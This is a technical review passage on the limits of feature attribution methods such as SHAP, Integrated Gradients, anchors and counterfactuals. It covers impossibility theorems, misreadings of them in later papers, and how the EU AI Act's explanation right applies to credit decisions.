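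With the scores of many people, the applicant can plot income scores against incomes. The points lie on the curve gⱼ, shifted up or down by a constant, so the plot shows the slope, which a single score does not show. The recourse question of Bilodeau and colleagues compares average outputs over two intervals, and averages estimated from the points could be wrong if the curve has a spike between two neighbouring incomes. A limit on how steep the curve can be would bound this error.

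When features interact, SHAP and IG can give a feature a score with the opposite sign to its effect on the output. Take f = x₁·(4x₂ − 3) with baseline (0, 0). When x₂ is 1, the output is x₁, so it rises as x₁ rises. When x₂ is 0, the output is −3x₁. SHAP averages these two effects because it switches the features from their baseline values in both possible orders, and in one of them x₂ is still 0 when x₁ is switched. For x₂ = 1, it therefore gives x₁ the score ½·(−3x₁) + ½·x₁ = −x₁. IG gives the same score.

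| Input | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Only x₁ differs between these inputs. The output rises by 1, but the score of x₁ falls by 1. The rest of the change appears in the score of x₂, although x₂ is the same in both inputs.

Adding up all the scores for each input would give the right answer, because completeness implies that the difference between the two sums equals the difference between the two outputs, whether or not the features interact. But this requires two inputs that differ in only one feature, and anyone who can obtain attributions for such a pair can usually run the model on both and compare the outputs.

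Some interactions are still visible in the plot of scores against values. In an additive model, everyone with the same income has the same income score. If people with equal incomes have different income scores, the model has interactions, and the plot is not a reliable guide to what a change in income would do.

### Features with few values

The proof needs feature values both inside and outside the neighbourhood. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether an applicant owns a home, has only one other value to move to, so any neighbourhood that allows a change already covers the whole range. In an additive model the score is then informative. Suppose that the applicant has the value 1 and that a share q of the baseline has the value 0. The score is

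gⱼ(1) − [(1 − q)·gⱼ(1) + q·gⱼ(0)] = q·(gⱼ(1) − gⱼ(0))

so as long as q is not zero, its sign shows whether the output is higher with the feature or without it.

The problem returns when a third value is possible. Let the input be 0, the neighbouring value 1 and the baseline 2. One function takes the values 0, 1 and −2 at these points, and another takes 0, −1 and −2. The input's score is +2 for both functions, but moving the input from 0 to 1 raises the first function's output and lowers the second's.

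Interactions between features can make scores misleading even when each feature has only two values. If both features in f = x₁·(4x₂ − 3) are yes-or-no, an applicant at (1, 1) sees a score of −1 for x₁, although changing x₁ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects other counterexamples for features with few values. In some of them, a feature that is relevant to the prediction scores 0 while the remaining features have non-zero scores. The paper also gives a family of Lipschitz-continuous regression models with misleading scores. The output of a Lipschitz-continuous model can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. So neither a limit on steepness nor a small number of feature values makes SHAP scores safe in general.

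### Conditional SHAP

Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for marginal SHAP and leave the conditional version to future work. Conditional SHAP is complete but not linear, because a feature's score also depends on the features that correlate with it. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) notes that even for a linear model, the conditional score follows the additive formula only if the features are independent. So when features are correlated, subtracting one person's conditional score from another's does not generally recover the curve.

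Conditional SHAP can still fail in the same way. With a single feature, the two versions give the same score. If t is 0 in half of the data and 3 in the other half, models A and B both have an average output of −1 and an output of 0 at t = 0, so t gets a score of +1 there in both models. If we add a second feature that always equals t and that neither model uses, conditional SHAP gives each feature a score of ½ in both models, so the user still cannot tell them apart.

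Conditional scores can also credit a feature the model does not use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that this can help an auditor looking for proxies, as in redlining, where a lender uses an applicant's district as a stand-in for race. But it causes false alarms for an auditor who wants to know whether the model responds to the watermark itself.

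### How other papers report the theorem

The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and IG, so it does not show that these properties are incompatible. Some recent papers nevertheless describe it as an incompatibility result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", and repeats the claim in its review of related work.

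The same review states that the theorem "constrains methods satisfying linearity". This is more accurate but omits completeness, and it is hard to reconcile with the other description. The mistake may come from Caraker and colleagues' own result, which does concern properties that exclude one another. Their proof does not use Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, so the error does not affect it.

Sarpong and Commey make a similar claim in their taxonomy of additive attribution methods. Citing Bilodeau and colleagues, they write that no method can satisfy "a small set of reasonable desiderata", and conclude that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable. But the impossibility theorem is not about disagreement between methods, and it does not show that any desiderata conflict. Its proof depends on the fact that all complete and linear methods give the same scores in an additive model.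 Even though these methods agree, the user still cannot infer the slope from their scores.

The taxonomy's appendix contradicts its summary by listing completeness and linearity among the properties of both exact Shapley values and IG. The taxonomy also cites the paper by Bilodeau and colleagues with the wrong article number, e2319169121 instead of e2304406120.

These misreadings have practical consequences. Someone who thinks completeness and linearity conflict might look for a method that gives up one of them and consider the problem solved. Someone who thinks the theorem is about disagreement between methods might compute SHAP and IG, find that they agree, and trust the result.

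### Methods outside the theorem

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) summarise the theorem correctly and argue that it does not apply to their method. The method scores the internal components of a language model, such as neurons and attention heads. In each training step, it draws a random number k and computes a mask that favours the k highest-scoring components. The mask moves the other components towards the values they would have on a different input. The method then adjusts the scores so that the model better preserves its original behaviour when the mask is applied.

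Arora and colleagues prove that the method is neither complete nor linear. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the mask unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no fixed relation to the model's output. When the method runs on a single component, k alone determines the mask, and the score stays at its starting value of 0. Linearity would therefore force every score in an additive model to be 0.

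However, the theorem can still apply to a method that has neither property. In the earlier credit model, the IG scores are 1.5 for income and 0.5 for the deposit. Subtracting their average gives centred scores of 0.5 and −0.5. These sum to 0 instead of 2, so centred IG is not complete, and each depends on the other feature's score, so it is not linear either. Anyone who has the IG scores can compute the centred ones, so every test that uses centred scores is also a test that uses IG scores, and the theorem covers all of those. The same reasoning applies to a ranking of features by SHAP score, to the absolute values of scores, and to a saliency map that shows only the brightest pixels.

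Matryoshka Attribution also begins with centred IG. Arora and colleagues show that after one step of plain gradient descent, its expected scores are proportional to centred IG, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of components grows. How k is drawn determines how much each part of the path from baseline to input counts, and one choice weights all parts equally, as ordinary IG does. After this step the scores already lack completeness and linearity, but the bound holds for the centred IG scores they approximate.

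After many steps the scores depend on more than IG, so the theorem no longer applies. That does not prove that the method works. A method that gives every feature a score of 0 is useless, and the theorem does not cover it because it is not complete. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which Günther and colleagues prove is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function.

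Arora and colleagues have a better argument, which they also call more substantive. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend "a method that directly optimizes the task", and Matryoshka Attribution lets the user choose the loss, the quantity that training minimises. How much this helps depends on whether the loss matches the user's question. In Arora and colleagues' main experiments, the loss measures whether the model keeps its behaviour when low-ranked components take values from another input, and the scores apply to a whole data set. A high rank therefore does not show whether the output for one input would rise or fall if one component changed slightly. For that question, the loss would have to compare the model's outputs with the component set just above and just below its present value, and computing those outputs would already answer the question.

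## How much can one explanation reveal about a complex model?

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers complete and linear methods and applies to one question at a time, such as whether the output rises with income. In their 2025 paper, which has also appeared as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues ask more broadly whether an explanation of one prediction, produced by any method, reveals anything about how the model behaves on other inputs. They find that for several common methods, an explanation does so only with a fairly simple class of models or a guarantee that covers a whole region of inputs.

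### Two sets of possible models

The framework starts with what the recipient knows in advance, expressed as a class F of functions that the model could be. F might contain every decision tree with at most three levels of splits, for example, or every function that a random forest can learn. The recipient then sees the prediction f(x₀) for one input x₀. The functions that agree with it form the prediction set:

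P = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

The functions that also agree with the explanation form the explanation set:

Q = all g in P whose explanation at x₀ is the same as that of f

For the loan applicant with an income score of −0.02, P is the set of all models that would give the applicant the same output, and Q is the subset of P that would also produce the same scores.

An explanation is non-trivial if it excludes at least one function, so that Q is smaller than P. A plausible story that the lender invents without looking at the model is trivial. An "explanation" that repeats the prediction is also trivial, although it is perfectly faithful to the model.

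An explanation that excludes only a few functions may still be worthless. A decision tree has a constant output on each leaf, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. A gradient of zero at x₀ excludes only the trees that have a split exactly there, and for each of these, a nearly identical tree with its split slightly to one side remains possible. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if Q is less complex than P.

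### Fitting random labels

They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Draw n inputs x₁, …, xₙ from the data and toss a coin for each to get a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set that matches the labels best. The Rademacher complexity is the average quality of this match over many draws:

Rₙ(F) = E [ sup (1/n) · Σ σᵢ·g(xᵢ) ], where the supremum is over all g in F

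If all outputs lie between −1 and 1, the complexity lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 for a single function, because the coin flips match it as often as not, and 1 for a set that can match every possible labelling. An explanation is informative if Rₙ(Q) < Rₙ(P).

Straight lines give the simplest example. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, every model is a line with a slope between −1 and 1, and the prediction at x₀ = 0 is 0. The prediction set then contains the lines g(x) = bx. For one random input x, the best line has slope 1 or −1, depending on the label, and the match is |x|, which averages ½. If the recipient learns that the gradient at 0 is 0.3, only the line g(x) = 0.3x remains, and the complexity falls from ½ to 0.

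Now let each model stray from its line by up to 0.01, as long as it is differentiable and still equals 0 at 0. On a graph these models would look like straight lines. The best match is |x| + 0.01, so the complexity of P is 0.51, and it is still 0.51 after the recipient learns the gradient. A model can follow the line with slope 1 almost everywhere but have a slope of 0.3 at 0 because of a wiggle there that is much narrower than the distance to the random input. The gradient then reflects the wiggle and gives almost no information about the line. Günther and colleagues prove this for any number of features and for wiggles of any fixed height, however small.

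### Gradients of differentiable functions

The same idea proves the result for all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1. With probability 1, none of the random inputs equals x₀, so some ball around x₀ contains none of them. Any g in P can be changed inside this ball so that it equals f in the inner half and connects smoothly to g outside the ball. The new function belongs to Q and fits the labels as well as g does, so P and Q have the same complexity.

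Limiting the model's steepness does not by itself rule out this construction, because a wiggle that is very low and very narrow can still have a moderate slope. Knowing that the model is a polynomial does not help either if its degree can be arbitrarily high.

### SHAP and trees of any depth

SHAP averages the model's output over the whole baseline, so changing the model only near x₀ cannot produce arbitrary scores. But Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is still uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any depth with values between −1 and 1.

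With two features, such as income and savings, the score of income is

φ₁ = ½ · [f(x₁, x₂) − E f(X₁, x₂) + E f(x₁, X₂) − E f(X₁, X₂)]

Every term except the last uses the applicant's exact income or exact savings. On a plot of income against savings, the inputs that share one of these values form a cross through the applicant. The scores depend only on the model's outputs on this cross and the model's overall average output.

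Now suppose we draw n people at random and label each by a coin toss. If the features are continuous, with probability 1 none of these people lies on the cross. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore put each person in a separate leaf that is small enough to miss the cross and outputs that person's label.

These new leaves may shift the overall average, so the output in some other rectangle away from the cross has to change to offset them. If ten leaves each contain 0.01 per cent of the population, they shift the average by at most 0.002. Changing the output by 0.02 in a rectangle with 10 per cent of the population can offset this. The new tree has the same prediction and the same SHAP scores as the original, but it fits every label. The complexity of Q is therefore 1, the highest possible value, so SHAP has not reduced it.

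The argument works only if the model's outputs on the rectangle can change enough to compensate for its outputs elsewhere. If a model outputs 1 for every input, its SHAP scores are all zero, and by completeness its average output is 1. When 1 is the maximum output, only models that output 1 almost everywhere have that average. SHAP is therefore informative in this extreme case, which the published proposition overlooks.

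Correlated features can make SHAP uninformative even for a much simpler class of models. Günther and colleagues divide a square into a grid and consider models that are constant on each cell and have an average output of 0. If the data lie only on the diagonal, the SHAP scores depend on cells that contain no data. The outputs in those cells can be chosen to produce any required scores, so knowing the scores doesn't narrow down the outputs on the diagonal. If the data cover the whole square, SHAP is informative for models on the same grid.

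### Anchors and counterfactual explanations

An anchor is a simple rule that the input satisfies, such as "income above $50,000 and no past default". Its precision is the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision as the applicant. A counterfactual explanation is another input, usually a similar one, that gets the opposite decision. The table shows which explanations are informative about decision trees, given a large enough sample of random inputs.

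| Explanation | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no |
| SHAP | no | yes |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | no | yes |
| Anchor with precision 1 | yes | yes |
| Any counterfactual | no | yes |
| Nearest counterfactual | yes | yes |

An anchor with precision 1 fixes the decision throughout a region. If random inputs fall in that region and the coin flips give them the opposite label, no model in Q can fit those labels. The nearest counterfactual has the same effect, because every input closer to x₀ than the counterfactual must get the same decision as x₀. In practice, though, the software searches for a reasonably close counterfactual and does not guarantee that it is the nearest.

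### What restores the information

Gradients become informative if they are bounded and change slowly. Suppose the slope at x₀ is 2 and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. At a distance h in the direction of the gradient, the output is then at least f(x₀) + 2h − 2h², which exceeds f(x₀) as long as h is less than 1. If all the random inputs fall close to x₀ in roughly this direction and all the coins give −1, every function g in Q fits worse than its mirror image, 2f(x₀) − g. The mirror image belongs to P but not to Q, because its gradient points the other way. Such a draw has a positive probability, so the complexity of Q is strictly lower than that of P.

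If a model's gradient cannot change at all, the model is linear. As the permitted rate of change increases continuously from zero, the class of models approaches that of all differentiable functions. Günther and colleagues leave open which rates still allow useful explanations. They point out that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a limit on the rate can still allow some interesting models.

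For SHAP, limiting tree depth is enough. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and fitting some sets of random labels requires all of them, which leaves none to compensate for a shift in the overall average. Since the scores fix that average, the trees in Q cannot fit some labels that trees in P can. However, the proof needs at least 2ᴷ random inputs, which is more than a billion for a depth of 30.

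Alternatively, the provider can keep a complex model and add a guarantee to the explanation. A locally stable gradient explanation consists of the gradient, a radius, and a bound on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. If the model could be any differentiable function with bounded gradients, the gradient alone is uninformative, but adding the radius and the bound makes the explanation informative.

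Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to counterfactuals and SHAP in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. SHAP scores become informative if they stay within sufficiently small tolerances across a region where data can occur. Completeness then guarantees that the output in that region varies by no more than the sum of the tolerances. SHAP scores are not guaranteed to be this stable. The paper reports that, in a heart-disease data set, the 50 nearest neighbours of one patient include people of almost the same age whose age scores have opposite signs.

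One proposal is for providers to put these guarantees into plain language on an "explanation card". In one example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses a loan to someone without savings, and the counterfactual explanation is that saving 100 Deutschmarks would reverse the decision. According to the card, saving more would also work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but changing jobs could alter the decision. The provider can only write such a card after examining the model's decisions on inputs near the applicant's, so the extra information comes from access to the model, not from a better formula for the attribution scores.

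### Two apparent conflicts

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient is enough to answer the recourse question perfectly in a small enough neighbourhood. This is compatible with the finding that the gradient is uninformative, because that finding is based on Rademacher complexity, which depends only on behaviour at randomly drawn inputs. For any given draw, some models have neighbourhoods too small to contain any of those inputs.

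The result about additive models is more surprising because SHAP recovers each curve gⱼ of such a model up to a constant. Günther and colleagues nevertheless prove that SHAP is uninformative if the curves can be trees of any depth. A single explanation gives only one point on each curve. A one-feature tree is a step function, and if it can have any number of steps, someone can change it in tiny intervals around the values of the randomly drawn people and adjust it slightly elsewhere to preserve the average.

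For these models, a second explanation does not help either. Even if the recipient has the scores of two people who earn $40,000 and $45,000, the model could still give any output for someone who earns $43,217.

Günther and colleagues state more generally that any number of uninformative explanations remain uninformative together. This is true of SHAP on deep trees, because randomly chosen people also miss a finite number of crosses, but it is not true of every class of models. Suppose each model equals either h or −h, except close to two inputs p and q, where it can vary freely. Suppose also that the slopes at p and q have the same sign in every model based on h and opposite signs in every model based on −h. The gradient at either input alone leaves both h and −h possible, but the two gradients together reveal which one the model is based on. The example is contrived, but it means that the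 general statement needs a separate proof for each class of models.

Auditors or groups of users can pool many decisions and explanations and check them for consistency. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this check requires.

### Does the definition ask too much?

The definition is weak in one respect, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. With 20 features and a grid of 10 intervals per feature, the proof that SHAP is informative requires almost 10²⁰ random inputs. Günther and colleagues accept that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that being informative is not enough. They name measuring the amount of information as the next step.

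In another respect, this definition of informativeness is too strict. Rademacher complexity lets the best-fitting function depend on the random inputs and labels, whereas a lender's model is already fixed when the next applicant arrives. An anchor with a precision of 99 per cent is uninformative for deep trees by this definition, because the exceptions can lie in tiny boxes around whichever people happen to draw the opposite label. But anyone who predicts that the next applicant who satisfies the rule will get the same decision has a 99 per cent chance of being right, whichever deep tree the lender uses, and that is useful by any ordinary standard. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from uninformative explanations.

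This objection is not enough to defend SHAP or the gradient. By completeness, SHAP scores do reveal the model's average output. But for deep trees with continuous features, how the total is divided among the features restricts the model only on the cross, and the next applicant will almost certainly fall outside it. The gradient restricts a differentiable model only in an arbitrarily small region.

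The assumption of continuous features matters more. Loan forms contain yes-or-no questions and ages in whole years. Anyone who matches the applicant on even one yes-or-no question lies on the cross, so the proof for deep trees no longer works. Such data resemble the grid, where SHAP is informative in principle but may need enormous samples.

One could also object that an explanation should account for one decision and need not help anyone reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues reply that the common algorithms all probe the model at other inputs, so their results depend on its behaviour there. This is a good reason to expect an explanation to give some information about those inputs, but it does not show that every recipient needs it.

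In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) judge an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. They prove that it adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already makes the best possible use of the features and the prediction, because the explanation is computed from these. An explanation can therefore help only people who fall short of this ideal. An explanation that rules out no models might still help a doctor use a prediction better, but only an experiment with doctors could show whether it does.

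### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanation algorithms are hard to defend for auditing, regulation and high-risk uses unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. They apply this conclusion to the EU's AI Act in particular. Bordt, Finck and colleagues had already criticised using such algorithms to meet legal duties when the provider might manipulate the explanation (*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, 2022). The newer results also apply when the provider is honest.

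The most relevant provision for a refused borrower is Article 86 of the Act, which Günther and colleagues discuss in their 2026 paper. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank.

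This wording does not require feature attributions or an account of how the model treats other inputs. A bank could explain that an automated score decided the case, and state which data the score used and which threshold it missed. The mathematical results therefore do not make Article 86 impossible to satisfy, but they do cast doubt on whether a list of SHAP scores alone from a complex model would be meaningful, especially if the applicant reads it as advice. Günther and colleagues (2026) suggest that deployers could build their explanations from explanation cards, which providers would supply under Article 13. That article requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output.

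Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law grants the same right. If a bank refuses a loan without human involvement, the applicant already has a right to some form of explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for stand-alone Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. If Article 86 is one of these, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Lawyers could dispute whether it has any effect before the requirements for high-risk systems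 begin. If it does, a bank may owe applicants an explanation 16 months before its supplier has to provide the information needed to write one.

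## Which desirable properties of an attribution exclude each other?

Designers of attribution methods often start with a list of properties that good scores should have, but some lists are impossible to satisfy. For example, Taimeskhanov and Garreau point out that requiring scores to sum to the model's output itself, without any baseline, contradicts requiring unused features to score zero. A model that outputs 1 for every input uses none of its features, so every feature should score zero, but the scores would have to sum to 1.

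Four theorems prove that no scores can have certain less obvious combinations of desirable properties. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues instead limits what a user can infer from scores.

### A constant slope and a recoverable output

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function f(x) = w·x + b in each. Since the model applies the same formula to all inputs in a region, one might want their scores to depend only on w and b, not on where the input lies within the region. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call this property weak dependence. The gradient has this property because it equals w.

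Completeness conflicts with weak dependence. If the scores are constant throughout a region, so is their sum, but the output changes as the input moves. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that the conflict remains even if completeness requires only that some formula gives the change in output from the baseline, using the two points and the scores at each. They also call this weaker requirement completeness, but "recoverability" describes it better, since the scores need not sum to the change in output. In a linear model, the gradient w meets this requirement because the change in output is w·(x − x′).

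With more than one region, the gradient fails. Take two models with a single feature:

f(x) = x + 2·max(0, x − 1)

g(x) = x + 2·max(0, x − 2)

The functions f and g both have a slope of 1 at the baseline x = 0 and a slope of 3 at the input x = 3. But f rises from 0 to 7 between these points and g only from 0 to 5, so the slopes at the two points do not determine the change. Near the input, f equals 3x − 2 and g equals 3x − 4, and the gradient does not depend on the intercept.

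The general proof relies on counting parameters. With D features, the linear function in each region has D weights and an intercept, but there are only D scores. If the scores vary continuously with the weights w and the intercept b, two different linear functions must share the same scores, and no formula can recover both from them. The paper does not state this continuity condition, but the proof needs it, because a discontinuous function can encode two real numbers in one, for example by interleaving their digits.

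IG has the opposite weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret use a function with weights 1 and 3 when both features are at most 1, and weights 3 and 1 when both exceed 1. The additive model x₁ + 2·max(0, x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2·max(0, x₂ − 1) is a continuous version. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG and SHAP give it the same scores:

| Input | Slopes for x₁ and x₂ | Scores of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
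| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

The output responds three times as strongly to x₁ as to x₂ at all three inputs, but x₂ gets the higher score at the first input, the two features tie at the second, and x₁ gets the higher score at the third. As before, the scores disagree with the gradient because they measure level rather than slope.

Srinivas and Fleuret propose to score the network's biases, the constants inside its units, as well as its inputs. The output of a ReLU network is then exactly

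f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

where b now stands for all the biases. For the two models above, the input term is 3 × 3 = 9 in both cases. The bias term is −2 for f and −4 for g, which gives the correct outputs of 7 and 5. These "full-gradients" satisfy both requirements, but they can be hard to use. For the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, all the credit goes to a bias and none to the only input. When Srinivas and Fleuret merge the scores into one saliency map, they lose the guarantee again, as they acknowledge.

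A provider could repair this more simply by publishing the region's intercept alongside the gradient, since only one number is missing. The theorem therefore rules out explanations with exactly one number per feature, which is a fairly mild restriction.

### A useful direction and a continuous score

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust. Suppose a user can change an input by at most δ and wants a particular result, such as acceptance. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points in the direction of a change that is small enough and achieves this result. If several directions work, it can point in any of them, and if none does, it can be anything. An attribution is robust if it changes continuously with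 the input. The proof requires only very mild conditions on the user's goal.

One of their examples is an automated check of profile pictures. The check computes d, the average brightness of the person minus that of the background, and accepts the picture if d² is at least 5,961, which means d is above about 77 or below about −77. Suppose the user can change d by up to 100.

At d = −50, the user must lower d, because raising it by 100 only brings it to 50. At d = 50, the user must raise it. A recourse-sensitive score for d is therefore negative at −50 and positive at 50, and if it is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in between. A score of zero gives the user no direction, even though every user between −50 and 50 has a change that works. So no continuous score can be recourse sensitive, even if the method has perfect knowledge of the model.

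The full proof uses a function with the same shape, low in the middle and high on both sides, and embeds it along a line in a space with more features.

SmoothGrad produces continuous scores, so it must sometimes fail to provide recourse. For f(x) = x², it gives the score 2x, which is zero at x = 0, even though moving either way would increase the output. Fokkema and colleagues also tested LIME, SHAP and gradient methods on profile pictures. For one rejected picture, every method produced a flat saliency map. Following a flat map brightens or darkens the whole picture evenly, or leaves it unchanged, so the contrast stays the same.

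IG can fail far more often than the theorem requires. Suppose the model is f(x) = exp(−x²), the baseline is 0, and users want to lower the output by a certain factor. The IG score is f(x) − 1, which is negative for every x except 0. If x is greater than δ, a user who follows the sign and lowers x moves towards the peak, so the output rises.

Counterfactual explanations that point to the nearest accepted input always provide recourse, but they can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. Let f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1, so the model rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1. The shortest way out is straight away from the centre, so the explanation reverses direction when an input moves from just left of the centre to just right of it. This jump occurs at the rejected point furthest from the decision boundary. As the input approaches the boundary, the recommended change shrinks smoothly to zero.

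Points with more than one nearest accepted input have zero volume in this kind of example, but Fokkema and colleagues warn against dismissing them, because everyone close to such a point has a near neighbour who gets very different advice. Both pieces of advice are correct, so the jump harms nobody who simply follows the explanation. It matters more when two almost identical applicants compare the advice they received. Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse, which seems right when the aim is to help users change a decision.

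They also discuss ways to keep both properties. If the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the nearest accepted input is unique and varies continuously with the original input. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition, but the picture check does not. Another option is to give advice in terms of more abstract features. "Increase the contrast" is correct for every rejected picture, although the user must still work out how to do it.

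A method could also return the set of all useful directions. For the picture check, this set contains only "lower d" below about −23, both directions from there to 23, and only "raise d" above 23. The set still changes suddenly at two points, but the advice never switches directly from one direction to its opposite. Fokkema and colleagues suggest defining robustness here with a notion of continuity for sets, and whether a method counts as robust depends on which notion is used. The set of directions satisfies upper hemicontinuity, for example, which allows the set at a point to include options that are missing nearby, but not to lack options that are present arbitrarily close to it.

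### One line for every neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad, IG and a standard way of approximating SHAP, all fit a linear function to the model. They differ in which points they fit and how they measure the error. For example, SmoothGrad matches the model's gradient at randomly perturbed copies of the input, and IG matches it along the line from the baseline to the input.

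Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns the error d that even the best linear function must make somewhere in the input space:

d = min over linear g of [max over x of the error between f(x) and g(x)]

However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the explanation is a linear function, so its error reaches at least d at some point. The largest error in any neighbourhood containing that point is then also at least d.

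For f(x) = x² between −1 and 1, with the absolute difference as the error, the best line is the constant ½. Its largest error is ½, at −1, 0 and 1, so d = ½. The tangent at the input x = 0.5 is x − 0.25, and its error is (x − 0.5)². This error is at most 0.01 within 0.1 of the input, but it is 2.25 at x = −1.

The theorem is weak because it shows little more than that a straight line does not match a curve everywhere. The bad neighbourhood could be far from the input, where no data occur, and a single bad point is enough. If the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem excludes nothing.

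Han and colleagues argue that looking for the best explanation makes no sense without first specifying a neighbourhood. For example, an applicant who could earn $5,000 more needs a line that fits the model within $5,000 of their present income. IG fits the model all the way to the baseline, which may be much further away. As a minimum test, Han and colleagues also recommend that a method exactly recover the model whenever the model is as simple as the explanation.

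### One ranking for every retrained model

Caraker and colleagues study how retraining a model with a different random seed can change the ranking of its features, even if the new model predicts just as well. They mostly examine each feature's average absolute SHAP score over many inputs, but their main argument applies equally to the scores for a single prediction.

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and average 0. Consider these two models:

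f = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂

f′ = 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂

The two models give the same output for every real person, so no test on real data can show that one is better. But at x₁ = x₂ = 1, SHAP gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0.6 and 0.4 for the first model and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second.

SHAP scores are robust to small changes in the model, but this does not help here. Taimeskhanov and Garreau define one such robustness property, which requires two models with nearly equal outputs on all inputs to get nearly equal attributions. SHAP satisfies it, but the property does not cover f and f′, because they output 0.2 and −0.2 at the artificial input (1, −1), which never occurs in the data.

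Suppose we want a ranking of the features that is total, stable and faithful. A total ranking puts one of x₁ and x₂ above the other. A stable ranking is the same for both models. A faithful ranking never puts a feature below one with a lower score in the model. A ranking that puts x₁ above x₂ is unfaithful to f′, and one that puts x₂ above x₁ is unfaithful to f, so no ranking has all three properties.

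The proof requires only that two acceptable models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues call this condition the Rashomon property. Correlation helps explain why such models exist, though the proof doesn't use it. If two features have symmetric roles in the data, swapping them in any model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores swapped.

Two features can be strongly correlated without forming an unstable pair. In data from the lender Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much to the predictions. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in this data set.

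The paper's formal definition of faithfulness has a problem. It requires x₁ to rank above x₂ whenever the model gives x₁ a higher score, which makes a tie unfaithful. Faithfulness and stability then already exclude each other, even if ties are allowed. Under the looser definition used above, an attribution with ties can be both faithful and stable. That definition also agrees with how the paper measures unfaithfulness elsewhere.

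### What Lean checked

Caraker and colleagues verified the impossibility proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, but many of the Lean project's 305 checked statements depend on additional assumptions about how training works.

The most important of these assumptions concern boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how such models can favour one of two correlated features. If the first tree splits on income instead of savings, it removes part of the signal that both features carry. Both features are then less useful to later trees, but income keeps a slight advantage. Over thousands of trees, importance concentrates on whichever feature was used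 first.

Caraker and colleagues quantify this by assuming that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. They also assume that with T trees and correlation ρ, the first feature gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and each feature correlated with it gets (1 − ρ²) times as many. The first feature is then 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as each of the others.

At a correlation of 0.9, this formula predicts a ratio of 5.26. In their experiments, the ratio of splits was 1.99 for trees with a single split, 1.30 for trees of depth 3 and 1.90 for trees of depth 6. The Lean proof establishes that the formula follows from the assumptions, but it cannot establish that real trees satisfy them. Caraker and colleagues add a correction factor fitted to the data and treat the bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. The work in Lean also revealed two contradictions in their original set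 of assumptions.

### How often rankings change

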